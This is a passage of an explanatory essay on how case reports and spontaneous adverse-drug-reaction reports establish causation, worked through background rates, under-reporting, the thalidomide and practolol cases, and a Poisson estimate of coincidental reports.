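# How a few case reports can prove a drug harmful, and whether AI failures can be judged the same way

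## What is a case report, and why does it usually prove little?

A case report describes one patient who fell ill after using a medicine, vaccine or other product. Doctors publish case reports in medical journals, and doctors, patients and companies also file them with drug regulators. Several reports of the same illness after use of the same product make up a case series. Stricker and Psaty (2004), in *Detection, verification, and quantification of adverse drug reactions*, counted case reports among the most important tools of observational research. Yet doctors and courts generally treat them as weak evidence that a product caused a harm, and a hypothetical case shows why.

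Anna is 58 and has aching joints. Her doctor prescribes a painkiller that has been on the market for four months. Three weeks later her skin and eyes turn yellow, and blood tests point to hepatitis, an inflammation of the liver. She stops taking the painkiller and recovers within two months. Her doctor suspects that the drug caused the hepatitis.

That suspicion is reasonable, but Anna's illness may be a coincidence. Hepatitis has many causes, including viruses and alcohol, and many people get it without taking a new drug. The background rate of a harm is how often it occurs in comparable people who did not use the product. Suppose that an illness like Anna's affects one person in 10,000 each year, whether or not they take the new painkiller, and that 600,000 people start taking it. About five of them will fall ill within a month of the first tablet even if the drug does not harm the liver,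 and the timing will look suspicious to each patient's doctor. Stricker and Psaty note that hepatitis is among the most common reasons for withdrawing a drug, and that its high background rate makes the cause hard to determine.

The illness may also have come before the drug. Viral hepatitis sometimes begins with painful joints, well before the skin turns yellow, so the pain that sent Anna to her doctor could have been its first symptom. Sometimes the harm looks exactly like the disease being treated. Stricker and Psaty give the example of drugs for an irregular heartbeat, which can themselves cause an irregular heartbeat. A doctor with one such patient has little evidence to show whether the drug or the disease is responsible.

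Another drug could also have caused the injury. Anna might have just finished a course of amoxicillin-clavulanic acid, a common antibiotic combination. In one study of British general-practice records, people who took it had about six times the risk of liver injury of those who took amoxicillin alone. If her doctor did not ask about antibiotics, the report will mention only the painkiller. The diagnosis could also be wrong. A gallstone stuck in the bile duct turns the skin yellow too, and it can pass without treatment.

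The last rival explanation is that doctors report selectively. Thousands of people took the painkiller without trouble, and nobody wrote to a journal about them. Other patients developed hepatitis while taking decades-old drugs, and their doctors saw nothing worth reporting. Doctors tend to write when a sudden illness follows a new drug, so such coincidences are heavily over-represented in published reports.

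Anna's recovery after she stopped the drug is some evidence that the drug caused her hepatitis. Stopping a suspected cause to see whether the harm goes away is called dechallenge, and *Reference Guide on Toxicology* (Eaton, Goldstein and Henifin, 2025) lists the effect of ending an exposure among the considerations that bear on causation. But many cases of acute hepatitis clear up anyway, so she would have been about as likely to recover if the cause had been a virus or a passing gallstone.

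A stricter test is rechallenge, which means restarting the suspected cause to see whether the harm returns. If Anna took the tablets again and turned yellow again three weeks later, the same coincidence would have to have happened twice, with the same delay. Doctors seldom try this on purpose after a serious illness, because the second attack may be worse than the first, and they cannot try it when the patient has died or the damage is permanent.

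### From the doctor to the regulator

Anna's doctor can write to a journal or send a form to a monitoring centre. The form would be a spontaneous report. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Annex I* (2024) defines this as an unsolicited communication about a suspected reaction to a medicine, made by a health professional or consumer outside any study or organised data collection. The report may go to a company, a regulator or another body such as a poison control centre. In the United States, such reports end up in a database run by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). On March 11, 2026, the FDA moved its older collection of drug reports into a new Adverse Event Monitoring System.

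Stricker and Psaty thought much better of the journals than of the monitoring centres. A published report is detailed, reviewers have checked it, and anyone can read it. In 2004 they described the centres as short of staff and swamped with reports that companies had to file by law. Most of these, they said, concerned known reactions or events unrelated to the drug. They cited a review of 18 important adverse reactions in which voluntary reporting, mostly through the literature, had detected and verified 14.

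Monitoring centres look for signals. A signal is information, from one source or many, that suggests a possible new link between a product and a harm and is strong enough to investigate. The European Medicines Agency's formal definition requires a likelihood "sufficient" to justify "verificatory action". European regulators then check that the documentation supports a possible new link, decide whether the signal needs discussion at EU level, rank it by urgency, assess all the available evidence and recommend what to do.

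The vocabulary can mislead an outsider. Regulators call a signal "confirmed" when they have agreed to look into it further, and the agency states that confirmation does not imply an established causal relationship. They call a signal "refuted" when they could not establish causation at that point, which does not show that the product is harmless. Many signals are never confirmed or refuted. Stricker and Psaty complained that in daily practice nobody systematically follows signals up, partly because the company that holds the licence has no economic interest in finding a problem.

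### Why the reports do not add up to a rate

Suppose that the database now holds twelve reports of hepatitis after the new painkiller. Dividing twelve by the number of people who took the drug would not give a rate that we can reliably compare with the background rate, because both numbers are unreliable.

The twelve reports are an undercount, and nobody knows by how much. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had looked intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many had reached the official reporting systems. In the median study, 94% had not. The middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. Twelve reports would stand for about 67 patients if 82% of cases go unreported, and for 600 if 98% do.

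Doctors report serious reactions somewhat more often than others, but they still leave most unreported. In studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median share missing was 85%. Even toxic epidermal necrolysis, a reaction in which the skin comes away in sheets, often goes unreported, though it is very hard to overlook. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a review, says that Canada's monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of the country's 674 episodes over six years. Part of the explanation lies with the professionals themselves. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) set out to update an earlier review that had found a strong relation between under-reporting and what professionals knew and believed about reporting.

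Other errors push the count up. The FDA warns that its database contains many duplicates, and reports whose contents no one has medically confirmed. European guidance also describes "stimulated reporting", the extra reports that arrive after a warning letter to doctors, a newspaper story or a class action. A jump from twelve reports to sixty may therefore mean that the drug is doing more harm, or only that it has received more publicity.

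A reporting system collects accounts of people who fell ill, but it doesn't record how many others took the drug without falling ill. In a disclaimer reproduced by the law firm Reed Smith, the FDA says it cannot determine the true frequency of an event from these reports alone, because events may be under-reported and it lacks information about how often people use the product. Sales figures can provide a rough estimate of the number of users, but they don't show how many cases went unreported.

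### Whether a drug can do harm, and whether it did

Anna wants to know whether the painkiller inflamed her liver, while the regulator wants to know whether it can inflame anyone's. Lawyers call the regulator's question general causation and Anna's specific causation. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter of the manual on scientific evidence written for American judges, distinguishes whether an agent is capable of causing a disease from whether it caused the disease in a particular individual.

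Researchers usually answer the general question by comparing groups. For vaccines, the Institute of Medicine's *Causality and Evidence* (1994) describes the conventional approach as comparing the rate of the illness in vaccinated people with the rate in otherwise similar unvaccinated people. Such a comparison reveals little about Anna herself. If users of a drug get hepatitis at twice the background rate, half of the cases among users would have happened anyway, and nobody can tell whether hers is one of them without further evidence.

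A case report starts with one patient. In principle that is enough, because proving that a drug injured one person (specific causation) also proves that it can injure people (general causation). In practice, doctors nearly always need to know that a drug can cause an injury before they can tell whether it did so in a particular patient. Anna's doctor has good reason to suspect the antibiotic, because studies have already shown that it can harm the liver. Nobody yet knows whether the painkiller can, so to blame it the doctor would have to assume what the case is supposed to prove. The judges' manual, as quoted in Schachtman Law's *Showing Causation in the Absence of Controlled Studies*, therefore calls anecdotal reports "more helpful in generating lines of inquiry than in proving causation", though it qualifies this with "ordinarily".

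### The evidence hierarchy, and what trials miss

Medicine has turned this caution into a ranking. The Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine at Oxford first issued its levels of evidence in 1998, and the current version, Oxford CEBM's *Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine 2011 Levels of Evidence* (2011), has a separate row for rare harms:

| Level | Evidence about a rare harm |
|---|---|
| 1 | Systematic review of randomised trials, or an n-of-1 trial |
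| 2 | Randomised trial or, exceptionally, an observational study with a dramatic effect |
| 3 | Non-randomised controlled cohort or follow-up study |
| 4 | Case series, case-control study or historically controlled study |
| 5 | Reasoning from mechanism |

This row does not list single case reports separately. The American ear, nose and throat society (AAO-HNS) adapted the Oxford levels for its own guidelines and put single case reports in level 5, below case series.

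Case reports rank low largely because they lack a comparison. Anna's doctor can't know what would have happened to her without the painkiller, and many similar reports would still lack that comparison. An n-of-1 trial has only one patient, but it ranks at the very top because the patient takes the drug and a dummy pill in alternating periods. It is in effect a planned series of dechallenges and rechallenges. The Oxford group allows users to raise the level of a study when the effect is large or very large, and its introductory document, Oxford CEBM (2011), describes the ranking as a short-cut for busy people that no one should use without "a healthy dose of judgment".

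Trials are at the top of the table, but they are usually far too small to detect rare harms. If a drug harms a fraction *p* of its users, the chance that *n* users all escape harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*. This is the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to fellow surgeons who boasted of operations without complications. When none of *n* patients has had the event, the risk could still be as high as 3/*n*, with 95% confidence, provided that *n* is above 30.

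So if 3,000 people take the painkiller in trials and none develops hepatitis, the true risk could still be one in 1,000. If it is really one in 10,000, the chance of seeing no case among the 3,000 is about 74%, and the company would need 30,000 people on the drug to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. One case would hardly help, because the investigators would be in about the same position as Anna's doctor is now. Even in the most favourable situation, where the illness never occurs without the drug and half the participants get a placebo, the smallest difference that passes the usual test of statistical significance is six cases against none. Producing six cases on average takes about 60,000 people on the drug.

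Real trials fall well short of that. Stricker and Psaty say they are typically small, with up to 1,000 patients. Most also enrol relatively healthy people with only one disease, leave out pregnant women, children and the elderly, and end too soon to catch slow harms such as cancer. Many more people take a drug once it is on sale. Stricker and Psaty give the example of a country of 60 million, where a drug that 1% of people take in a year has 600,000 users. A harm that affects one in 10,000 users would then produce 60 cases, of which the authorities might hear about four to nine at the usual rates of under-reporting.

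Controlled studies can follow, but they are also poorly suited to rare harms. A cohort study, which tracks users and non-users over time, is of little use when the illness is very rare. In a case-control study, researchers start with people who already have the illness and find out what they took, which works well only if the drug is commonly used. Both kinds of study take time, and patients keep taking the drug in the meantime.

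Controlled studies often don't finish the inquiry that case reports start. Stricker and Psaty, who wanted more epidemiology, conceded that most drug withdrawals rest on case reports and case series alone. Not all of those decisions were provisional. A few cases settled some harms for good, including the limb defects in children whose mothers had taken the sedative thalidomide in pregnancy. The doctors who reported those cases had no control group either, and in principle they faced the same rival explanations as Anna's doctor. The question is how they could rule those explanations out.

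## What settled the thalidomide and practolol cases?

The German company Chemie Grünenthal introduced thalidomide in 1956, at first for influenza and then as a sedative. Nobody had found a lethal dose, which was a strong selling point when people often died of barbiturate overdoses. The Australian radiologist McCredie writes in *The thalidomide story* that the drug, sold as Contergan, took 40% of the German sedative market, and that Grünenthal began marketing it for morning sickness in 1957. Distillers, a Scotch whisky producer that wanted to expand into medicines, bought the rights for Britain and the Commonwealth. Its managers thought Grünenthal had done the appropriate tests.

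The early tests of thalidomide were poor. According to *The History of Thalidomide*, the early animal studies didn't measure the drug in the animals' tissues, so a drug that the gut had barely absorbed could seem harmless. An early clinical report covered 300 patients but had no placebo group and didn't state how long they took the tablets. Nobody tested thalidomide on pregnant animals before pregnant women took it, according to Understanding Animal Research's *Sixty years on*.

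### From the first babies to the withdrawal

German doctors recognised a new pattern of malformation in 1959. Some babies had hands that grew almost directly from the shoulder (phocomelia), and others had no arms at all. Many also lacked ears or had malformed hearts, kidneys or intestines. McCredie puts the death rate around birth at 40%. In 1960 two paediatricians presented a pair of such infants at a meeting in Kassel. In September 1961 another paediatrician, Hans-Rudolf Wiedemann, warned in print that cases were accumulating, but nobody had yet found the cause.

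A different side effect led Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, to suspect thalidomide. Jan Vandenbroucke, a Dutch epidemiologist writing for the James Lind Library, reports that one mother of a malformed baby had felt tingling and weakness in her hands and feet while taking the drug. Lenz warned Grünenthal, and on 18 November 1961 he presented his findings at a conference in Düsseldorf. About a week later a newspaper reported the suspicion, and Grünenthal withdrew the drug in the last days of November. Distillers withdrew it in Britain in early December.

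William McBride, a Sydney obstetrician, became famous for a letter that the Lancet published on 16 December. The letter can't have prompted the British withdrawal, because Distillers had withdrawn the drug two weeks earlier. McBride had also warned the company privately.

### Two counts from opposite ends

UNSW Embryology's *William McBride* (2016) reproduces McBride's letter, which is three short paragraphs long. He wrote that almost 20% of the babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide in pregnancy had multiple severe abnormalities, with especially striking damage to the bones. He compared this with a usual rate of about 1.5% for congenital abnormalities of every kind. (The online copy has 15%, evidently because the decimal point was dropped.) He didn't say how many women he had treated, so his figure could mean 2 babies out of 11 or 20 out of 105. He ended by asking whether other doctors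 had seen anything similar.

McBride did have one advantage over Anna's doctor, who knew of a single patient. He had prescribed the drug liberally after a company representative convinced him of its value, so he had some idea of how many of his own patients had taken it and had healthy babies.

Lenz worked in the other direction, starting with babies who had phocomelia and asking what their mothers had taken. Of 46 mothers, 41 had taken a thalidomide preparation in early pregnancy. This is not conclusive on its own either, because a popular drug turns up in many patients' histories, whatever their condition. We would also need to know the share of mothers of healthy babies who had taken it.

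A high estimate of the share of pregnant women who took thalidomide is enough here. Thalidomide had 40% of the sedative market, so if every pregnant woman in Germany had taken a sedative, about 40% would have taken thalidomide. If the drug was harmless, Lenz would then have expected to find it in about 18 of his 46 histories, but he found it in 41. The odds of exposure were 41 to 5, or 8.2, among his cases and 2 to 3, or about 0.67, in the population, so they were about twelve times as high among the cases. For a rare outcome, that ratio is close to the number of times higher the risk is with exposure. The real share of pregnant women who took thalidomide in the critical weeks must have been far below 40%. If it was one in twenty, the ratio would be about 156.

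Five mothers had no record of taking the drug. This does not necessarily weaken Lenz's argument, since some women had probably forgotten taking a sleeping tablet or did not know what was in it. McCredie writes that mothers who had denied taking the drug admitted it when compensation became available. Similar limb defects also have other causes, including a rare inherited mutation.

Both counts are persuasive mainly because phocomelia was so rare. One American series of more than 10,000 pregnancies contained no cases, so by the rule of three the background rate was very probably below three in 10,000, and perhaps far below. McBride's 20% included other severe abnormalities, but if only 5% of his exposed babies had had phocomelia, that would still have been more than 150 times the highest plausible background rate.

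The rival explanations for Anna's hepatitis also looked much weaker for thalidomide. Doctors could not mistake another condition for a missing arm. Women took the drug for morning sickness and sleeplessness, which had long been common in pregnancy without causing an epidemic of limb defects. They had taken it as tablets and as syrup, under several brand names, in Germany, Australia and Japan, so another medicine could explain the defects only if women had taken it alongside thalidomide in all these cases.

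The geography of the cases also implicated thalidomide. McCredie notes that West Germany had thousands of affected babies and East Germany had none, while Canada had more than 150 and the United States almost none. East Germany had not allowed thalidomide onto its market, and the FDA had not approved it. Fallout from nuclear weapons tests, which many people suspected at the time, would have crossed both borders.

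McCredie dates the end of the epidemic to eight months after the withdrawal, which is about the delay one would predict. The embryo is vulnerable roughly five to seven weeks after the mother's last period, and birth comes at about forty weeks. Women who were in that vulnerable period when the drug was withdrawn in late November 1961 would have given birth in the second half of July 1962. This amounts to a dechallenge on whole countries, and it is better evidence than Anna's recovery because epidemics of missing limbs were not known to end on their own.

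### Seventeen days of pregnancy

Vandenbroucke credits Lenz with a thorough epidemiological investigation, in which he compared how often the defect occurred among thalidomide users with how often it was expected in the general population, and worked out which weeks of pregnancy carried the risk. So it is only partly true that case reports alone proved thalidomide harmful, although Lenz had no control group in the modern sense.

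Working out when in pregnancy the drug caused harm took longer. Lenz and a colleague, Knapp, first put the dangerous period at days 37 to 50 after the last menstrual period. In 1965, Edelgard Nowack published a study that drew on 945 records of malformed babies whose mothers reported taking thalidomide (translated by Newman, 2014, in *English translations of 3 early German papers*). She kept only the 82 in which prescriptions, medical records or precise statements showed which days the mother took the drug. For each defect, she looked for the interval in which all or nearly all the mothers had taken it.

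| Defect | Dated cases | Sensitive days after the last period |
|---|---|---|
| Missing ears | 14 | 34–38 |
| Missing or tiny thumbs | 6 | 35–40 |
| Missing arms | 10 | 38–43 |
| Phocomelia of the arms | 37 | 38–49 |
| Phocomelia of the legs | 18 | 40–47 |
| Missing legs | 3 | 41–45 |
| Defects of the lower leg and foot | 8 | 45–47 |
| Thumbs with three segments | 3 | 46–50 |

All the external damage fell between days 34 and 50. The defects followed a sequence, with ears first and the lower leg near the end, and earlier exposure tended to do worse damage. If thalidomide had not caused the defects, the day on which a woman took it would not have predicted whether her child lacked ears or had a deformed foot. It is hard to think of a bias that would produce this order. Mothers of malformed babies may have searched their memories harder than other mothers, but they had no reason to misremember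 the date differently for each defect.

The data were not perfect. Nowack selected cases with documented intake in early pregnancy, so her 82 cases could not show that the drug was harmless later on, although she reported no harm from late intake among the 945. She also explained some of the exceptions by late conception, which makes the fit look slightly better than it was. One mother whose child had no external ears had taken the drug only on days 45 to 48. Nowack could only note that the child's father was Japanese and that two other children in Japan had also suffered damage unusually late. Hospital notes could also be misleading. One woman's notes recorded two tablets, but she said she had received one every night of her stay except one.

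The companies withdrew thalidomide in November 1961 because of Lenz's count, McBride's private warning and bad publicity. This more exact evidence became available only over the next few years.

### What the company disputed

Grünenthal had resisted earlier complaints about thalidomide. Adults who took the drug had developed nerve damage in the hands and feet, which left many of them permanently disabled. McCredie writes that the company strenuously denied these reports and settled legal threats out of court, even as German state authorities moved the drug from open sale to prescription. Vandenbroucke describes the whole affair as one of "detection and denial" and says the company took years to give in. That account fits the nerve damage better than the birth defects, since the company withdrew the drug only days after Lenz's lecture.

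Prosecutors brought Grünenthal's managers to trial near Aachen in 1968, and the defence disputed that thalidomide had caused the birth defects. Nobody could explain how the drug injured an embryo, and Lenz had not run an experiment. One theory was that thalidomide did not deform embryos but kept alive already deformed ones that would otherwise have miscarried. If so, women who didn't take the drug must have been conceiving limbless embryos just as often and losing nearly all of them. The theory also doesn't explain Nowack's sequence, because there is no reason a drug that only preserved damaged embryos would preserve earless ones when taken on day 35 and ones with deformed feet when taken on day 46.

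By the time of the trial, the animal evidence had also come to count against the company. According to Understanding Animal Research, which advocates animal experiments, researchers found damage in the offspring of rats and rabbits, and within ten years in those of seven other small mammals and eight species of monkey.

The trial of Grünenthal's managers ended in December 1970 without a conviction, after the company had agreed to pay 100 million marks to the affected children. The judges nevertheless held in their closing decision that thalidomide had caused the malformations, and added that legal proof does not require the kind of certainty that natural scientists look for.

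Even after thalidomide was known to cause birth defects, assessors had to decide which children it had injured. Compensation attracted new claimants, some with no proven exposure. McCredie joined the assessment work because McBride asked whether X-rays might help. More than fifty years after the drug was withdrawn, the British trust for survivors paid for Newman's translations. Newman wanted a "gold standard" for diagnosis and found about 186 children, described in three German papers, whose mothers had a documented prescription for the drug.

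### Practolol: skin, eyes and abdomen

After 1961 several governments set up systems to catch the next thalidomide early. In Britain doctors could report suspected reactions on a yellow card to what became the Committee on Safety of Medicines. In 1970 the chemical company ICI began selling practolol in Britain as Eraldin. It was a beta-blocker, a drug that reduces the effect of adrenaline on the heart, and doctors prescribed it for high blood pressure, angina and irregular heartbeat.

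The first published warnings came in 1973, when two groups of doctors described a few patients on practolol with an illness resembling lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissues. These reports raised little alarm because lupus occurs without any drug, doctors already knew that some heart medicines could cause a form of it, and the patients tended to recover.

In *Cutaneous and ocular reactions to practolol*, the dermatologists Felix, Ive and Dahl (1974) described 21 patients with rashes. The rashes looked like psoriasis at first, but differed slightly on close examination, and some patients' eyes were also affected. Another group reported a much stranger complication that year, sclerosing peritonitis, in which the membrane around the bowel thickens into fibrous tissue and can block the intestine. In *Untoward effects associated with practolol administration*,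 published in March 1975, Wright reported 27 patients whose eyes had become dry and scarred. Three of them had lost most of their sight. Some also had rashes, ulcers in the nose, peritonitis, inflammation around the lungs or damage to the inner ear. Most symptoms improved when the patients stopped the drug, but most patients still produced too few tears.

Each complaint on its own was unconvincing evidence against practolol. Roland Moyle, a health minister, told Parliament in October 1976 that the skin and eye reactions were of a type that can occur spontaneously (Hansard, 1976). Middle-aged people get rashes, and many have dry eyes. A doctor who saw one of these complaints in a patient on practolol was about as badly placed as Anna's doctor to judge whether the drug had caused it.

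The combination was harder to attribute to chance. Suppose that one person in 1,000 develops such a rash over a few years, and that one in 1,000 develops such eye damage. If the two are unrelated, one person in a million will have both, so we would expect about 0.1 such patients among 100,000 users of a harmless drug. These rates are invented, and assuming independence makes the combination look rarer than it is, because immune diseases often attack the skin and the eyes together. Lupus was a sensible first guess for that reason, but it does not usually wrap the bowel in fibrous tissue. Doctors knew of no disease that produced all these injuries, and they were finding them together in people who took practolol.

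Many patients switched from practolol to another beta-blocker without trouble, although some doctors soon reported similar rashes with other drugs of the class. The patients who switched still had the same heart disease, and their new tablets had a similar effect on the heart, so neither the disease nor that effect was a likely cause.

A Danish team also restarted the drug on purpose. Søndergaard, Wadskov and colleagues (1976), in *Aggravation of Psoriasis and Occurrence of Psoriasiform Cutaneous Eruptions Induced by Practolol*, studied twelve patients, eleven of them with skin trouble. In most, symptoms had appeared only after 10 to 26 months on practolol. The rashes faded within days of stopping and were gone after three weeks, except in one of the three patients with long-standing psoriasis, whose skin had improved but not cleared. Five patients volunteered to take the drug again, and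 all five had skin symptoms within three days.

That is strong evidence, though not equally strong for all five patients. Three already had psoriasis, and their first symptoms were burning and itching in old patches, which patients might report simply because they knew they had taken the drug. The team did not describe using placebo tablets. But two of the three developed new psoriasis within about a week, which expectation explains poorly. Søndergaard and colleagues stopped giving test doses to patients with eye symptoms once they realised that the damage might be permanent.

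### How many reports, and among how many users

The minister David Owen told Parliament that the Committee on Safety of Medicines became aware of practolol's skin and eye disorders in June 1974 (Hansard). He said the committee had received "a number of reports" about the drug before then, without saying how many, but none that caused serious concern. In another answer (Hansard, 1976), he credited the discovery to "routine monitoring of all drugs". Teeling Smith (1982), in *Adverse Reactions and the Community*, instead credited individual doctors' case reports, as with thalidomide, and considered the yellow-card system of 1974 far less sensitive than it later became.

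By the end of 1974 ICI itself had 164 reports, and it wrote to every doctor. The committee followed with a formal warning early in 1975. After that the regulator's files filled up quickly, as Hansard (1978) and a later answer in Hansard (1978) show:

| Date | Reports of suspected reactions held by the committee |
|---|---|
| 30 November 1975 | 1,034 |
| 30 November 1976 | 1,261 |
| 30 November 1977 | 1,623 |
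| 30 November 1978 | 2,185 |

The total number of practolol reports doubled in the three years after ICI restricted the drug to hospitals, but most of the reactions dated from 1974 or earlier. Doctors had been seeing practolol injuries for years and had blamed something else, or nothing, until they read in a journal what to look for. Of roughly 1,620 reports received by November 1977, 25 concerned deaths, according to Hansard (1978). The reports included about 1,256 references to skin reactions, 1,130 to eye damage, 309 to deafness and 197 to sclerosing peritonitis, and many patients had more than one of these.

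This was stimulated reporting on a large scale, and it must also have brought in reports of ordinary rashes and dry eyes. Moyle told Parliament that some of the events would probably have happened anyway or were due to other drugs. Nobody could determine the cause of every event individually.

The peritonitis reports were easier to interpret. Mann (2007), in *An instructive example of a long-latency adverse drug reaction*, re-examined the anonymised yellow cards for all 201 reported cases and found no other cause that could explain all or even most of them. This check was needed because sclerosing peritonitis does have other causes. Merkle and Wörnle (2012), in *Sclerosing Peritonitis*, name dialysis through the abdomen as the main one and note that there are no useful figures on how often people without a known risk factor get the disease.

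Mann concluded that the yellow-card scheme could detect a reaction that takes a very long time to appear. That seems generous, because the committee had only 64 reports of sclerosing peritonitis in September 1976, two years after doctors had described it in print, and most of the 201 reports arrived later. The scheme documented the disease well once doctors knew about it.

It is uncertain how many people took practolol. Owen put sales at around 250,000 patient-years, where a patient-year is one person taking the drug for one year, and said only that "many thousands" had used it. Teeling Smith gave about one million patient-years, perhaps because he included other countries or later use. The 201 cases of peritonitis amount to about one per 1,250 patient-years on Owen's figure and one per 5,000 on Teeling Smith's. Both rates are very high for a disease that most doctors had never seen, and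 under-reporting would make the true rate higher.

### The trial that practolol passed

While these reports accumulated, practolol was doing well in a large randomised trial. *Improvement in prognosis of myocardial infarction by long-term beta-adrenoreceptor blockade using practolol* (1975) describes 3,038 patients who took either 200 mg of practolol twice a day or a placebo, starting one to four weeks after a heart attack. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew which. The investigators had planned to enrol 4,000 people and treat each for at least a year, but they stopped early because other doctors had reported eye, skin and abdominal reactions to the drug.

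Patients on practolol had significantly fewer deaths, fewer sudden deaths, and less angina and irregular heartbeat. The reduction in deaths was almost entirely among patients whose heart attack had damaged the front wall of the heart. That finding is somewhat doubtful, as subgroup results often are, especially in a trial that ended early. The overall benefit is better supported, because large trials of two other beta-blockers, timolol and propranolol, in the early 1980s also found fewer deaths after heart attacks.

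The trial, the kind of study ranked highest in the evidence hierarchy, favoured practolol, but case reports ended its use. The two did not conflict, because the trial was large enough to measure deaths and heart trouble, which are common after a heart attack, but far too small to detect sclerosing peritonitis. About 1,500 people took practolol in the trial. At one case per 1,250 to 5,000 patient-years, they would have produced about one case in a year, or none. Even that estimate is optimistic, since the disease took four years on average to appear. Significantly more patients on practolol than on placebo left the trial because of suspected adverse reactions, but a higher number of withdrawals does not identify a new disease.

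The investigators thought that the benefit came from blocking adrenaline, which other beta-blockers also do. Because practolol had severe side effects in long-term use, they concluded that doctors should use a different beta-blocker. If practolol had been the only drug of its kind, the same evidence of harm might have led to a warning and closer monitoring for heart-attack patients instead of withdrawal.

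Regulators hesitated. ICI first advised doctors to keep practolol for conditions in which they considered it the best choice, then limited it to hospitals in July 1975. Mann dates the withdrawal to December 1975, while Teeling Smith says the tablets remained on the market until September 1976. Three months after that, in Hansard (1976), Moyle still called practolol a useful drug in certain serious heart disorders. In *Testing times*, Abraham and Davis (2006) compared Britain's handling of the affair with American practice. They concluded that thalidomide had not made British regulators strict, and described a culture of "reluctant regulation". Teeling Smith would answer that practolol, unlike thalidomide, saved lives, so its benefits and harms were harder to weigh. That is a fair point about the decision to withdraw the drug, but by the spring of 1975 there was little left to dispute about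 whether practolol had caused the harm.

### Background rate, delay and mechanism

Thalidomide's harm was easier to show from the background rate, because phocomelia was almost unheard of and someone examines every newborn. Practolol's injuries ranged from common rashes to a very rare peritonitis, in patients who were about 60 years old and often had other illnesses. A dermatologist saw the rash, an ophthalmologist the eyes and a surgeon the blocked bowel, so any one specialist was unlikely to see the whole syndrome. The Danish dermatologists, for example, recorded no peritonitis or ear disease among their twelve patients. When doctors put the injuries together, the rare peritonitis made it more credible that practolol had caused the common ones too.

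The delay between taking the drug and seeing the harm also differed greatly. Thalidomide acted within a few days of intake, and the result was visible at birth about eight months later. Because the window was so narrow, timing became some of the best evidence against the drug. Practolol's rash usually took more than a year to appear. For the peritonitis, Mann found an average of 201 weeks from the first dose (by chance the same number as the cases), with a range from 26 to 606 weeks. The longest interval, over eleven years, must have ended well after the drug had left general use. A patient may take many other medicines and develop other diseases over such a long period, so the interval is weak evidence about the cause. The persuasive timing evidence for practolol came from stopping and restarting the drug, which was a suitable test only for the skin reactions. Drugs can take even longer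 to do harm, as the hormone diethylstilbestrol did when it caused tumours in the daughters of women who had taken it in pregnancy.

Nobody understood the mechanism in either case at the time. McCredie found the same pattern in X-rays of five Australian children and then 50 British ones, and argued that thalidomide injured sensory nerves in the embryo, so the limbs failed to grow. Her theory did not become the accepted explanation. In 2010 a Japanese team found that thalidomide binds to cereblon, a protein that helps cells mark other proteins for destruction. In 2018 two groups showed that this leads cells to destroy SALL4, a protein the embryo needs to form limbs. People with an inherited fault in the SALL4 gene can have limb defects much like those caused by thalidomide. The 2018 findings came 57 years after Lenz's lecture in Düsseldorf, when hardly anyone still doubted that the drug caused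 the defects.

The practolol case has not been resolved in the same way. In 1976 the British authorities set up a panel under the pharmacologist James Crooks, whose agenda included the mechanism of the syndrome. Researchers reported that patients' blood contained antibodies against a breakdown product of the drug, which would have suggested an immune reaction. A later attempt to repeat the finding failed, even with help from the people who had developed the test, possibly because the original blood samples had deteriorated or run out. Rabbits and guinea pigs given the breakdown product attached to protein made no antibodies against it. No animal test is known to have reproduced the syndrome, either before or after the drug was withdrawn.

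## How many cases does it take to rule out coincidence?

A few dozen cases could show that thalidomide was harmful because phocomelia hardly ever occurs without it. In *Learning how to control biases in studies to identify adverse effects*, Jick (2008) recalls a 1977 scheme that compares the background rate of an illness with the risk added by any given drug. If a drug often causes an illness that is otherwise rare, doctors may recognise the harm without a designed study. If it seldom causes a common illness, such as heart attacks in elderly people, an observational study will not readily reveal the harm, and neither will a randomised trial unless it is very large.

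Suppose 100,000 people take a drug for a year and it makes one in 10,000 of them ill, or ten people. If the illness normally affects one person in a million each year, we would expect 0.1 cases among these users without the drug, so ten cases would be a hundred times the expected number. Now suppose the illness is a heart attack, which 1% of the users would have had anyway. The drug then raises the total from 1,000 to 1,010. Chance alone moves such a total by about 32 in either direction, so nobody would notice the extra ten. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting them would need more than 15 million people in each group.

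Between these extremes, someone has to do a study. If an illness affects one person in 1,000 and a drug doubles that risk, 100,000 users will have 200 cases instead of 100. But if 10,000 doctors treat ten users each, about 98% of them will see no cases. Only a researcher with everybody's records can see the doubling. Jick's group found such an effect in the computerised pharmacy and hospital records of a Seattle health plan. Taking oestrogen after the menopause raised the risk of cancer of the womb lining more than eightfold, but only after four years of use. Even an effect this large is hard for a doctor to notice, because older women also get this cancer without oestrogen, and after four years there is little reason to connect the cancer to the drug.

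Even when doctors can notice a harm unaided, they may take a long time to do so. Jick calls the way they discovered thalidomide's effects "unacceptably inefficient", because an estimated 9,000 babies were born with phocomelia before anyone recognised the cause.

### Counting the coincidences

Jick's scheme doesn't say how many reports are enough. Bégaud and colleagues (1994), in *False-positives in spontaneous reporting*, proposed a way to calculate the largest number that could reasonably be coincidental. It starts from the number of coincidental reports we would expect if the drug were harmless:

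expected coincidences = users × background rate × time window × share reported

The time window is the period after a patient takes the drug in which a doctor would suspect it of causing harm. If doctors report every coincidental case, the formula gives five for Anna's painkiller, the same number estimated earlier.

The actual number will vary around that average, following a Poisson distribution when cases are rare and independent. If we expect *m* cases, the chance of seeing exactly *k* is e^(−*m*) *m*^*k* / *k*!. When *m* is small, the chance of three or more is close to *m*³/6, so it falls about a thousandfold each time the background rate falls tenfold. The table shows the result for a harmless drug with 100,000 users, a one-month window and complete reporting.

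| Background rate per year | Expected coincidences | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3 | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.83 | 5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.083 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0083 | 1 in 10 million |

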